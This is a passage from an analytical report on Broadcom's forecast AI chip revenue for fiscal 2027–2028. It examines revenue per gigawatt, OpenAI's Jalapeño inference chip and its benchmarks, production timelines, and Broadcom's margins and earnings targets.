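OpenAI also plans to buy 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia. On paper, these purchases are in addition to Jalapeño. OpenAI agreed to the AMD and Broadcom plans in the same month, so it intended to use both. The chips also do partly different work, since AMD sells Helios for training as well as inference.

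Jalapeño chips and GPUs compete for inference work, and for OpenAI's money and powered sites. If OpenAI has less of either in 2028 than it hoped, it will have to decide what to cut. GPUs are more flexible, because OpenAI can move them from inference to training if its needs change, but Jalapeño does inference at half the cost of a GPU, if Tan is right.

OpenAI's existing commitments slightly favor AMD. OpenAI has agreed to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware and would give up shares if it didn't deploy it, but it is contractually committed to deploying only the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño planned for 2027. Other suppliers are therefore unlikely to displace Jalapeño in 2027, but they give OpenAI an alternative if the chip or its successor disappoints.

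Anthropic is also spreading its purchases among suppliers. In July it agreed to take 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs, with the first due in the first half of 2027, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026). AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy far more TPUs, 15 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028, so for now Anthropic looks more like it is adding a backup than preparing to stop using TPUs.

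### Who chooses the chips in a rented data center

A lab that needs computing power can rent it from a cloud company, which buys and installs the chips. The cloud company has to consider what it would do with them if the lab left, and GPUs are much easier to rent to someone else than chips designed around OpenAI's models. Some cloud companies also design their own accelerators, as Amazon does, or have ties to a chipmaker.

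On the September call, Arya said the labs often depend on cloud providers for land, power and buildings, and sometimes on "NVIDIA-related entities". He asked how freely the labs could choose their chips, and why Tan was so sure the business would go to Broadcom.

OpenAI is unlikely to put Jalapeño in the sites TensorWave is designing for it during their six-year contract. TensorWave runs only AMD hardware, has AMD's venture arm as an investor, and is planning the sites around Helios racks. A landlord can therefore determine which chips a tenant uses, but OpenAI had agreed to use AMD's chips a year before it signed with TensorWave, so in this case it chose a landlord to match the chip.

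Anthropic has committed $276 billion to three cloud companies, and about 56% of it goes to Amazon and Microsoft. Broadcom may sell those two networking chips, but most of their share will probably pay for other companies' accelerators.

Tan partly conceded Arya's point, saying "Short term, you're right," but predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would become large data center operators themselves. He said they want to run their own sites as fast as they can and that this is already happening. But he described it as the long-term outcome, and Broadcom's forecast ends in October 2028. OpenAI will still be renting into the 2030s under a deal it signed with TensorWave two months after the call.

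Broadcom's stronger answer is the AI XPV platform, which it set up in June with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund computing for Anthropic and OpenAI. The platform raises money for hardware built around Broadcom's chips, so no cloud company has to choose them. Each lab still needs a building, but a landlord who provides only space and power has less reason to care whose chips the lab installs.

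The first $35 billion is paying for 1 gigawatt for Anthropic, and the partners aim to fund more than 20 gigawatts for the two labs by the end of 2028. When Buchalter asked whether most of the 15 gigawatts planned for 2028 would be funded this way, Thuener said only that Broadcom would look at each case. The labs can choose Broadcom's chips for those gigawatts only if someone agrees to finance them.

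### The points in dispute

Broadcom and its doubters disagree on four main points:

- **How much hardware the revenue requires.** If Tan's figure for revenue per gigawatt is right, Broadcom can reach $230 billion with far fewer than the 20 gigawatts planned for 2028. If Rasgon's is right, it needs nearly all of them.
- **Whether OpenAI will want and receive 5 gigawatts.** Tan can trace that demand to OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has other suppliers, and in September the second of the two chips it is counting on had not yet gone to the factory.
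- **Whether suppliers can build the chips and customers can house them.** Tan says Broadcom has secured the parts and checked the sites. Doubters see a long chain of factories and construction projects in which one delay can hold up finished chips.
- **Who bears the cost.** Broadcom says outside investors will fund the labs' hardware and that it will give only "modest" guarantees where necessary. Jack Adair of Melius pointed out on the call that its maximum exposure on the first $35 billion was about $29 billion.

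## What the forecast implies in gigawatts, growth and profit

Broadcom gave its forecast in dollars, but Tan described most customers' plans in gigawatts. Comparing the two requires a figure for revenue per gigawatt, and Rasgon's and Tan's figures are too far apart for both to fit the forecast and the plans.

### How the gigawatts add up

Tan's figures for Anthropic (15 gigawatts), OpenAI (6.3) and Meta (3) add up to 24.3 gigawatts over 2027 and 2028. Tan accepted Rasgon's total of about 30, which would leave about 5.7 for Google and the two unnamed customers, though this remainder is an inference.

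Rasgon's figure of 10 gigawatts for 2027 matches Broadcom's plan. Tan said in June that the company was "planning to ship 10 GW in 2027", according to MarketBeat's transcript. Rasgon's figure of 20 gigawatts for 2028 is his own.

The figures work out to $11.5 billion per gigawatt in both years ($115 billion for 10 gigawatts and $230 billion for 20), the middle of the $11 billion to $12 billion range that Rasgon put to Tan.

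### Two figures for revenue per gigawatt

Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would change with later generations of XPU. Tan put it at "$20 to $30 billion per gigawatt" and expected it to stay there, according to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He said each new chip costs more but also draws more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. If a chip's price and power draw both double, for example, revenue per gigawatt stays the same.

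The table applies both figures to the same plans. Percentages are shares of the $230 billion forecast for fiscal 2028.

| | At $11.5 billion per gigawatt (inferred) | At $20 billion (Tan's low end) | At $30 billion (Tan's high end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity that $345 billion buys in 2027 and 2028 | 30 GW | 17 GW | 11.5 GW |
| OpenAI's 5 GW in 2028 | $58 billion (25%) | $100 billion (43%) | $150 billion (65%) |
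| Anthropic's 10 GW in 2028 | $115 billion (50%) | $200 billion (87%) | $300 billion (130%) |
| Both labs in 2028 | $173 billion (75%) | $300 billion (130%) | $450 billion (196%) |

Even at $20 billion per gigawatt, sales to the two labs would exceed Broadcom's 2028 forecast for all customers by $70 billion. They would also exceed the 2027 forecast, because the labs' 6.3 gigawatts would bring in $126 billion and Broadcom expects $115 billion in total.

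Tan expects OpenAI to be Broadcom's second-largest XPU customer in 2028, behind Anthropic, so OpenAI can account for at most half of the $230 billion. That would be $115 billion, or $23 billion for each of its 5 gigawatts, if only those two companies bought chips. But Google plans to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year. If it spent only $20 billion in fiscal 2028, at most $210 billion would be left for the labs' 15 gigawatts, or $14 billion per gigawatt.

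Tan also didn't reject the lower figure when Rasgon contrasted $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt with the roughly $40 billion that a competitor, presumably Nvidia, had suggested for its own products. Tan replied that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU and told Rasgon, "You made my point exactly." That answer makes sense if Broadcom earns about $11.5 billion per gigawatt. At $20 billion to $30 billion, Broadcom's hardware would cost half to three-quarters as much as the competitor's.

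The conflict predates September. On the June call, Buchalter recalled that Broadcom had talked about $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, and pointed out that 10 gigawatts would then bring in far more than the $100 billion it was forecasting for 2027. Tan replied that revenue per gigawatt would rise with each generation, as XPUs gained memory and built-in processor cores. A rising figure would make the mismatch worse. Earlier on the call, Tan had told Ben Reitzes of Melius that dollars per gigawatt were "relatively stable", which is closer to what he said in September.

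Morningstar estimated that 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI would bring Broadcom $200 billion to $400 billion, a wider and lower range of $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Rasgon's figure is near the bottom of that range, and most of Tan's range is above it.

### Possible explanations

Tan says part of the gap exists because some sites will open late. But to raise the figure from $11.5 billion per gigawatt to $20 billion, Broadcom would have to assume that only about 17 of the 30 gigawatts counted toward its revenue. At $30 billion per gigawatt, fewer than 12 would count. A cut of 42% to 62% is much more than the "somewhat less" he described to Rasgon. Late sites are an especially weak explanation for 2027, because the 10 gigawatts Tan gave in June were what Broadcom planned to ship.

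Broadcom also ships chips before customers deploy them, so it could reach $350 billion of sales before all 30 gigawatts are in service. (CRN and the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* both quote Tan as saying Broadcom "will" ship that amount, so the "won't" in StatementDog's version is probably a transcription error.) But early shipment can't explain a low figure per gigawatt. If Broadcom shipped chips in late 2028 for sites that opened in 2029, its revenue would include chips for more gigawatts than customers deployed in the two forecast years, and the true figure per gigawatt would be lower than $11.5 billion.

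Revenue per gigawatt would be slightly higher if customers were planning by calendar year and Broadcom by fiscal year. Broadcom's forecast would then leave out the last two months of 2028, when shipments should be near their peak. If sales keep growing at the pace the forecast implies for 2028, moving both years to a calendar basis would raise the figure to about $13 billion. However, Tan told Rasgon that they were talking about fiscal years.

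Companies also measure gigawatts differently. Some count all the power that enters a site, including power for cooling and other equipment, while others count only what the computers draw. *AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Bernstein research note on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, estimates that server racks draw 78% of a data center's power. If customers' 30 gigawatts refer to whole sites and Tan's $20 billion to $30 billion refers to the racks alone, the racks would draw 23.4 gigawatts and Broadcom would earn $14.7 billion per gigawatt. That would close more than a third of the gap to $20 billion.

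Several of these explanations could apply at once. With the 78% adjustment, revenue per gigawatt would reach $20 billion if about a quarter of the planned capacity also arrived too late to count. Tan might call that "somewhat less". But $20 billion is only the bottom of his range, and nothing he said on the call suggests he was using two definitions of a gigawatt.

Tan may instead have given the price of complete racks, which contain many parts besides the accelerator and its networking. By June he was saying that Broadcom would sell only chips. If Anthropic's earlier $21 billion of rack orders cover the 1 gigawatt it is receiving in 2026, the racks cost about $21 billion per gigawatt, just inside Tan's range. The $35 billion that investors are providing for one gigawatt is also closer to his range than to Rasgon's figure.

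The Bernstein note's estimates of Nvidia's prices provide a check on this idea. Rasgon and colleagues estimated that a Vera Rubin rack costs $9.1 million and that a one-gigawatt site can power 3,557 of them, for a total of about $32 billion. The building and its electrical and cooling equipment would cost another $15 billion. Within each rack, the GPUs and their HBM cost about $5.05 million and the networking about $1.2 million. Those are roughly the parts Broadcom supplies in an XPU system, and at Nvidia's prices they come to $22 billion per gigawatt.

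If an XPU with its memory costs half as much as a GPU, as Tan says, and the networking costs the same, the total falls to about $13 billion, close to Rasgon's $11.5 billion and well below Tan's range. The comparison is rough because Tan may mean that an XPU does the same work for half the money, not that it costs half as much per gigawatt. Broadcom may also supply fewer of the cables and connectors than Nvidia does. Still, complete racks explain more of the gap than late sites or fiscal years do. But Tan described the $20 billion to $30 billion as "our content", which should mean only what Broadcom sells.

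Broadcom doesn't appear to have cleared this up since. *Broadcom Stock Has Gone Nowhere in 2026 Despite Doubling AI Revenue* (Asuncion, 2026) covers Tan's remarks at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, six days after the call. It reports that he described the forecasts for both years as limited by supply. He said Broadcom could largely lock in chips and memory, but he was less sure when the buildings to house them would be ready. The article gives no new figure for revenue per gigawatt.

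Until Broadcom explains the difference, $11.5 billion per gigawatt is the better figure for judging the forecast, because it comes from Broadcom's own revenue figure and the capacity total that Tan accepted. At that rate, OpenAI's 5 gigawatts would be worth about $58 billion, a quarter of forecast fiscal 2028 revenue, and each gigawatt that a customer delays would reduce that revenue by about 5%. Broadcom would have little room for late sites. If Tan's higher figure is right, Broadcom can reach $230 billion with 8 to 11.5 gigawatts, which is at most a little more than half of what customers plan.

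### The growth each quarter would need

Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI revenue in the quarter that ended on 1 November 2026. It has given only annual totals for the next two years, so the quarterly figures below are inferred by assuming that revenue grows by the same percentage every quarter within each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Growth per quarter |
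|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $24.2 billion | $27.0 billion | $30.1 billion | $33.6 billion | About 12% |
| 2028 | $41.2 billion | $50.6 billion | $62.1 billion | $76.1 billion | About 23% |

Broadcom has recently grown faster than this. Its AI revenue rose 54% in the August quarter, and its guidance implied another 30% in the next quarter. But on this path, the quarterly increase in dollars would grow from about $6 billion in the August quarter to $14 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2028. By then Broadcom would be selling AI chips at a rate of more than $300 billion a year.

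Growth would also have to speed up in the second year, although percentage growth usually slows as a business gets bigger. Steady growth of 15% a quarter would produce the same two-year total, with about $125 billion in fiscal 2027 and $220 billion in fiscal 2028. Broadcom forecasts less than that in the first year and more in the second, which fits Tan's statement that demand for 2027 exceeds what Broadcom can supply. But it also means that more of the total depends on fiscal 2028, which is harder to predict.

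Actual growth will probably be less even. Tan said in June that shipments in 2027 would come mostly in the second half of the year. If AI revenue reached $37 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, instead of $33.6 billion, it would need to grow about 18% a quarter to reach the fiscal 2028 forecast, with about $73 billion in the final quarter.

On either path, close to a third of fiscal 2028 revenue comes in the last three months, so a short delay would greatly reduce the year's total. If revenue stayed at $33.6 billion for one extra quarter and then followed the path in the table, Broadcom would sell about $188 billion of AI chips in fiscal 2028, $42 billion below its forecast, even if no customer canceled anything. Most of the missing sales would move into fiscal 2029.

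### Why XPUs lower the gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making a product. In the August quarter it was 94% for Broadcom's software and about 67% for its semiconductors. Thuener first said 76% for semiconductors but corrected herself later in the call, and only 67% fits the company-wide figure of 75%. As chips become a larger share of revenue, the company-wide margin falls even if neither division's margin does.

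Kirsten Spears, Thuener's predecessor as chief financial officer, said in June that AI networking had "very rich margins" and that TPUs and other custom chips had lower ones. Networking's share of AI revenue fell from almost 40% in the May quarter to 27% in the August quarter, and the semiconductor gross margin fell from about 70% to 67%. Tan expects networking's share to settle at around 30%, so the shift toward custom chips may not lower the margin much further.

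The other reason is the memory that Broadcom buys and includes in the price of an XPU. Thuener gave increasing memory content as a cause of the decline. As a made-up example, suppose Broadcom sells a processor for $100 that costs $30 to make, for a gross margin of 70%. If it adds $50 of memory and charges the customer what it paid, its gross profit is still $70, but on sales of $150, so the margin drops to 47%.

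Rising memory prices have the same effect. Rasgon and colleagues expected the price of the HBM in Vera Rubin to rise from about $17 a gigabyte to $48 in 2027. With Nvidia's likely markup of about 10%, the increase would add about $2.7 billion to the price of a gigawatt of racks. If Broadcom's customers face a similar increase, part of the company's revenue growth will come from more expensive memory and bring in little profit.

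Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin". He wants them to look at operating margin, which also deducts research, sales and administration costs. These costs grow much more slowly than revenue. In the semiconductor division, operating expenses rose 22% over the year to August, while revenue rose 127%.

### Whether $30 a share is realistic

One way to check Tan's target of more than $30 a share in earnings is to calculate the operating margin Broadcom would need to reach it. The calculation uses Broadcom's preferred adjusted figures and assumes that its other businesses don't grow.

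| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit at $30 a share | $148 billion | 4.94 billion shares, Broadcom's figure for late 2026 |
| Profit before tax | $176 billion | 16% tax, Broadcom's rate for fiscal 2026 |
| Operating profit | $179 billion | Assumes net interest costs stay near $0.6 billion a quarter |
| AI semiconductor revenue | $230 billion | Broadcom's forecast |
| Other semiconductor revenue | $17 billion | Assumes the $4.3 billion guided for the November quarter continues |
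| Software revenue | $35 billion | Assumes the $8.7 billion guided for the November quarter continues |
| Total revenue | $282 billion | Sum of the three lines above |
| Operating margin needed | About 63% | $179 billion divided by $282 billion |

Broadcom's operating margin was 68% in the August quarter, and the company forecast 66% for the next quarter. At 66%, the same assumptions give earnings of about $31 a share, so the target looks achievable if AI revenue reaches $230 billion.

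Broadcom has less room for its margin to fall than a comparison of 63% with 66% suggests, because software would shrink from 30% of revenue to about 12%. In the August quarter, software had an operating margin of about 84% and semiconductors had 61%. If both margins hold, software's smaller share of revenue would by itself lower the company-wide margin to about 64%, and earnings would be roughly $30.20 a share. To reach $30 a share, the semiconductor division would have to keep almost all of its current operating margin while selling about three times as much.

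Slower growth in operating expenses will help, but these were already only 6% of semiconductor revenue in the August quarter. If they doubled by fiscal 2028, they would fall to about 4% of revenue. The division could then still support $30 a share if its gross margin fell from 67% to about 64% over two years. The margin fell by about that much between the May and August quarters alone.

If software revenue grew by 10% a year for two years, it would add about $1 to earnings per share, and share buybacks would also raise earnings per share. But each $10 billion shortfall in AI revenue would subtract about $1 a share. A one-quarter delay would reduce revenue by $42 billion and bring earnings down to about $26 a share.

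The calculation also supports the view that Tan meant adjusted earnings, which leave out costs that were about $4 billion in the August quarter. If the $30 were counted after those costs, Broadcom would need an adjusted operating margin of about 69%, above its record of 68%, in a year when its most profitable division would make up a much smaller part of sales.

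## Jalapeño and OpenAI's path to 5 gigawatts

OpenAI's share of the fiscal 2028 forecast, about a quarter of the total, depends on Jalapeño and its successor. In late August 2026, OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño, and the successor was still being designed. Early tests suggest that Jalapeño is a very good chip, but it is less certain that OpenAI can go from a few racks at the end of 2026 to millions of chips in 2028.

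### Why memory speed limits inference

An LLM handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Memory speed is the main limit on decode, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

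For each new token, the chip has to read the weights it needs from the billions of numbers the model learned in training. It also reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the chip doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Most of this data is stored in HBM because the memory on the processor itself is too small to hold it.

The specifications OpenAI presented in August at the Hot Chips conference show that Jalapeño can do arithmetic much faster than it can read data from memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, the chip can do up to 13.4 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and read 15.4 terabytes a second from its HBM, or about 870 operations for each byte read. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. A chip serving a single user would therefore do only four operations per byte,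 leaving its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators get around this by batching, or reading each weight once and using it for many users' requests. By the same calculation, Jalapeño would need to batch about 220 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy. This estimate ignores the KV cache, which is different for each request. Larger batches produce more tokens from the same electricity but make each user wait longer for each token, so operators usually have to choose between lower costs and faster answers.

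Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU, the generation before Rubin, has a worse imbalance. It is slightly faster than Jalapeño at 4-bit arithmetic but reads only about 8 terabytes a second from memory, so it would need a batch more than twice as large. Jalapeño, like Rubin, gets its bandwidth from HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

### How Jalapeño moves less data

The chip has 64 groups of computing cores, each paired with its own slice of the HBM. A core gets most of its data from the slice next to it. In a GPU, data takes a longer route through a more complicated memory system. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that GPUs have to hide the resulting delays by doing more work at once. Jalapeño avoids much of the delay, but its programmers have to plan where to put each weight and each part of the KV cache.

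Inside each core, a grid of arithmetic units multiplies the model's weights by the incoming data. As in Google's TPU, the weights stay in place while the data moves past, so the chip does not have to keep reloading them. Jalapeño can also work on smaller blocks of numbers than the TPU, so it wastes less computation on models whose dimensions do not divide evenly into blocks.

Each core has a small, fast memory called a cache. The hardware is designed to load data into the cache before the core needs it, whereas most AI accelerators leave that job to software. The core has to wait if the data arrives late, so OpenAI uses Codex, its AI coding tool, to find programs that make the data arrive on time.

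TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the maturity of the chip's software a weak point, while Shan and colleagues consider the software already proven. OpenAI said its engineers and Codex took three open models outside the chip's original production plan and got them running fast within two months. But every new family of models still needs new low-level programs, so OpenAI will have to keep writing them.

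Large models also need more memory than one chip has. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up about 500 gigabytes, and a Jalapeño chip has 216 gigabytes of HBM. OpenAI therefore connects 128 chips in a rack, where each can send 600 gigabytes a second to the others. It can link 16 racks, or 2,048 chips, at 200 gigabytes a second per chip. Together, the chips in one rack could in theory read the whole model in about a quarter of a millisecond. Actual speeds are much lower, partly because the chips have to exchange results.

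Both networks use Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chips, and the layout Shan and colleagues describe would need about ten per rack.

OpenAI runs prefill and decode on the same chips because the balance between them changes during the day and between model generations. Some operators assign them to separate groups of chips, which would leave some chips idle whenever that balance shifted. OpenAI's approach should help Jalapeño stay useful in 2028. Shan and colleagues also reject the common description of Jalapeño as a chip only for OpenAI's models. Another company could in principle use it, but would need OpenAI's software or a replacement.

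### How long the chip took to develop

OpenAI counts nine months from Jalapeño's initial design to tape-out, which is compatible with the 16 or so that Shan and colleagues give because they start counting in mid-2024, when OpenAI hired the first members of the team. They date the tape-out to November 2025, which would put the start of OpenAI's nine months in about February 2025, after roughly seven months of hiring and early work.

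In a summary line of its June announcement, OpenAI also said the chip went from "design to production in nine months". That is wrong, because the same announcement describes engineering samples in a lab. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI was using those samples for work similar to answering Codex queries.

The first test results were published in August 2026, nine months after the tape-out and about two years after the first hiring. That is still very fast for a company's first chip. According to Shan and colleagues, AI-assisted design also shrank the chip's matrix engines by 10%, leaving room for more computing power.

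OpenAI already has a team for Jalapeño's successor, so nine months is the better guide to how long that design should take. Deploying the chip will take more time after that. Jalapeño will have taken longer to go from tape-out to first deployment than from initial design to tape-out.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI published its results on 25 August. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures the whole process of serving a request. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The table gives Jalapeño's result first and the Nvidia system's second. GB200 and GB300 are both Blackwell systems, and GB300 is newer.

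| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Seconds to complete a request | Top speed for one user, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | GB200 | 85,448 v 44,960 | 1.03 v 1.80 | 1,459 v 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | GB300 | 19,641 v 11,781 | 1.65 v 5.99 | 700 v 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | GB300 | 18,195 v 11,862 | 1.56 v 5.31 | 694 v 182 |

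Of OpenAI's two best-known figures, 1.9 times the work per watt is for the GPT-OSS model, and 3.6 times lower latency (the wait for a complete answer) is for DeepSeek R1. They also appear to come from different settings, because the short waits match the top speeds for one user, while peak output per kilowatt normally requires large batches. A customer is therefore unlikely to get both at once.

OpenAI also published a ratio of 104 for DeepSeek R1, measured at the GB300's top speed per user. At that speed, the GB300 produces 118 tokens per second per kilowatt and Jalapeño produces 12,258. The comparison shows that Jalapeño can serve many users quickly at the same time, but it uses the GB300's least efficient setting, so it is a poor guide to the cost of ordinary use.

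Jalapeño's lead in peak output per kilowatt shrinks as the models get larger, from 1.9 times for GPT-OSS to 1.5 times for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights. The comparisons used different Nvidia systems, which may explain some of the drop. OpenAI said Jalapeño's lead grew again on OpenAI's own most advanced models, but gave no figures.

OpenAI calculated these results using each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño's sustained draw in the tests was 550 watts or less, so the method may understate its efficiency. But it also leaves out the power used by other processors, switches and cooling. A complete system of 128 Jalapeño chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. When Shan and colleagues counted all the power a data center needs, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every setting.

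OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis to its lab and supplied all the figures. SemiAnalysis verified the InferenceX runs there alongside OpenAI's engineers and checked that the models scored as well on a set of math problems as they do on Nvidia's chips. These checks make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the results or gained speed by making the answers worse. But OpenAI controlled the hardware, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests.

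The most important missing test is AgentX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Agents build up long histories that the system has to store and retrieve, so a chip that does well on single questions may do worse with agents. Nvidia and AMD have published AgentX results on newer and larger models. Results for Jalapeño would be especially useful because OpenAI says it designed the chip with agents in mind.

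The tests also used an early version of the chip, called A0. A revised version, B0, was already in the factory in August, and Shan and colleagues expected it to do about 25% more work per watt.

### Whether Jalapeño costs half as much as a GPU

On the September call, Tan said Jalapeño can run leading models "at half the cost of a GPU", according to StatementDog. He did not say which GPU he meant, or whether the cost was for the hardware or for each answer it produces.

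His claim is plausible for the hardware, because $11.5 billion per gigawatt is about half of the $22 billion that similar parts cost in Nvidia's Rubin systems. But $11.5 billion is an average across all of Broadcom's customers, and OpenAI's price could differ.

The percentage saving is smaller for a whole data center. Including the remaining rack parts, the building and the electrical equipment, a gigawatt of Rubin costs about $47 billion. If OpenAI paid $11.5 billion instead of $22 billion for Broadcom's part and everything else cost the same, the total would fall by about 22%.

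OpenAI should care most about the cost of producing an answer. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Rubin produced nearly the same number of output tokens per dollar of total cost of ownership, which includes both buying and running the hardware. On that evidence, Jalapeño does not yet halve the cost of inference compared with Nvidia's current generation.

It may do so later. Unlike the Jalapeño results, the Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Shan and colleagues say the technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. Halving Jalapeño's cost would be enough to make Tan right. But the gain could be smaller than on a GPU, because speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity and Jalapeño has less of that relative to its memory speed. Rubin's software is also still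 improving.

Jalapeño's price advantage comes partly from Broadcom taking a smaller profit margin than Nvidia. Nvidia could respond by cutting its prices, and TechInsights expects Jalapeño to help OpenAI bargain with Nvidia. OpenAI would benefit whether or not Nvidia cut prices, but Broadcom would lose sales if cheaper GPUs led OpenAI to buy fewer XPUs.

### Which Nvidia chips it will compete with

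Blackwell is an easy comparison for a chip that enters service in 2027. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer one because it uses the same type of memory as Jalapeño and taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño did. They compared Jalapeño's results with the figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July 2026. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt, even without speculative decoding. Both sets of figures came from early hardware, but Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August.

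At its developer conference in March 2025, Nvidia scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, for 2028. According to Nvidia's July figures, Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as early GB200 systems. If Feynman improved on Rubin by a similar factor, Jalapeño would fall far behind, even with the 25% gain from its B0 version.

OpenAI has a strong reason to move to the successor as soon as it can. According to Shan and colleagues, data center power limits its growth more than money or floor space does, so it can't make up for less efficient chips by installing more of them.

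Jalapeño could still be useful in 2028 even if it is no longer among the fastest chips. TechInsights points out that business customers build their products around a particular model and expect OpenAI to keep running it for years. OpenAI could serve those older models on Jalapeño and use newer chips for its latest ones.

### From the 10-gigawatt agreement to a contract

OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would deploy 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators with Broadcom. The first racks were due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. The companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but they had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal and usually leaves the binding details to a later contract.

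In June 2026, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had "a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027" as part of the 10-gigawatt plan, according to AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. He did not say what either company would owe if it fell short. His September phrase, "planned deployment", sounds weaker, but he gave no sign that the contract had changed.

Tan claimed only line of sight for 2028. OpenAI's announcements in June and August mention neither the 1.3 gigawatts nor the 5, so both figures come only from Broadcom.

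| Period | Planned deployment | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | A small number of systems | OpenAI's stated plan |
| 2027 | 1.3 gigawatts | Under contract, according to Tan |
| 2028 | Over 5 gigawatts | Broadcom's expectation, based on OpenAI's plans |
| 2029 | Up to 3.7 gigawatts | What would remain of the 10 |

The 3.7 gigawatts for 2029 would be about a quarter less than the 5 planned for 2028, so OpenAI would have to expand the agreement to keep buying at the same rate. Work on a third-generation chip suggests that it may want to, though Wheatley said in September that the chip was still at the concept stage.

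OpenAI could also fall behind in 2028 and still meet the 2029 deadline. If it deployed only 3.5 gigawatts in 2028, it could complete the agreement by deploying 5.2 gigawatts in 2029. Broadcom would then fall short of its fiscal 2028 forecast, even though OpenAI had kept to the schedule it announced in 2025.

### From samples to a million chips

The Jalapeño chips that Broadcom shipped in the quarter to 2 August were probably samples or a very early batch. In June Tan said Broadcom had delivered silicon and expected production in late 2026. On 25 August Shan and colleagues wrote that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples. The quarter's shipments show that the chip works, but not that mass production had begun.

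Tan named Microsoft as one of the companies that would house Jalapeño, starting in 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom appears to have announced a completed deployment by early December. In late November, *OpenAI自研的Jalapeño推理芯片，什么时候才能量产商用？* (桌面研究所, 2026) still put the first small deployment in the near future and the wider rollout in 2027. This is weak evidence because AI wrote the article from already public information.

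The next goal is 100 megawatts, according to Shan and colleagues. At 160 kilowatts for each 128-chip system, that is about 80,000 chips. The 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 would take about a million chips, and 5 gigawatts would take about 4 million if all the chips were Jalapeño.

OpenAI was planning to collect reliability data with its data center partners through January 2027. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the chips arriving late in the year. That makes it harder to deploy all 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, because OpenAI needs time to install and test the last chips.

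A delay of a month or two would not necessarily hurt the $230 billion forecast. Chips that Broadcom ships in November and December 2027 count toward fiscal 2028, so Jalapeño shipments delayed into those months would move revenue from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2028.

Higher shipments at the end of 2027 would also help OpenAI reach 5 gigawatts. If Broadcom shipped 60% of the year's 1.3 gigawatts, or about 0.8 gigawatts, in the last three months and kept up that rate, it would ship about 3.1 gigawatts of Jalapeño over the following year. OpenAI would then need another 1.9 gigawatts, either from more Jalapeño orders or from the successor. The 60% is a guess, but the calculation shows that OpenAI could probably get a large part of its 5 gigawatts without the successor.

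### What happens after tape-out

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Jalapeño, uses the finished design to make masks, which carry the patterns it prints onto silicon wafers layer by layer. It then cuts the wafers into individual processors, and packaging joins each one to its HBM. Jalapeño took about six months to go from tape-out to the first working samples in OpenAI's lab.

Engineers then begin bring-up, in which they switch on the samples, look for faults and get the software running. If they find a serious fault, the design has to be changed and sent through the factory again, which can add months. Designers may also do this to improve a chip that already works, as OpenAI and Broadcom did with B0. Tan says Broadcom's TPUs go into production without a redesign, but Jalapeño's B0 version shows that not all of its XPUs do.

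The chip then has to pass production qualification, which tests whether it will keep working under heat and heavy use. OpenAI was still running these tests in August. Even after qualification, early production often yields many defective chips. Jalapeño's design reduces that waste because OpenAI can still use chips with some faulty cores or memory channels.

Neither company appears to have announced the successor's tape-out since Tan said in September that it was close. The table is based on the assumptions that the tape-out happened in November 2026 and that each later step takes as long as it did, or is expected to, for Jalapeño.

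| Step | Jalapeño | Successor at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | November 2025 | November 2026 (assumed) |
| Samples running in the lab | About May 2026 | About May 2027 |
| First small deployments | Planned for late 2026 | Late 2027 |
| Large shipments | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

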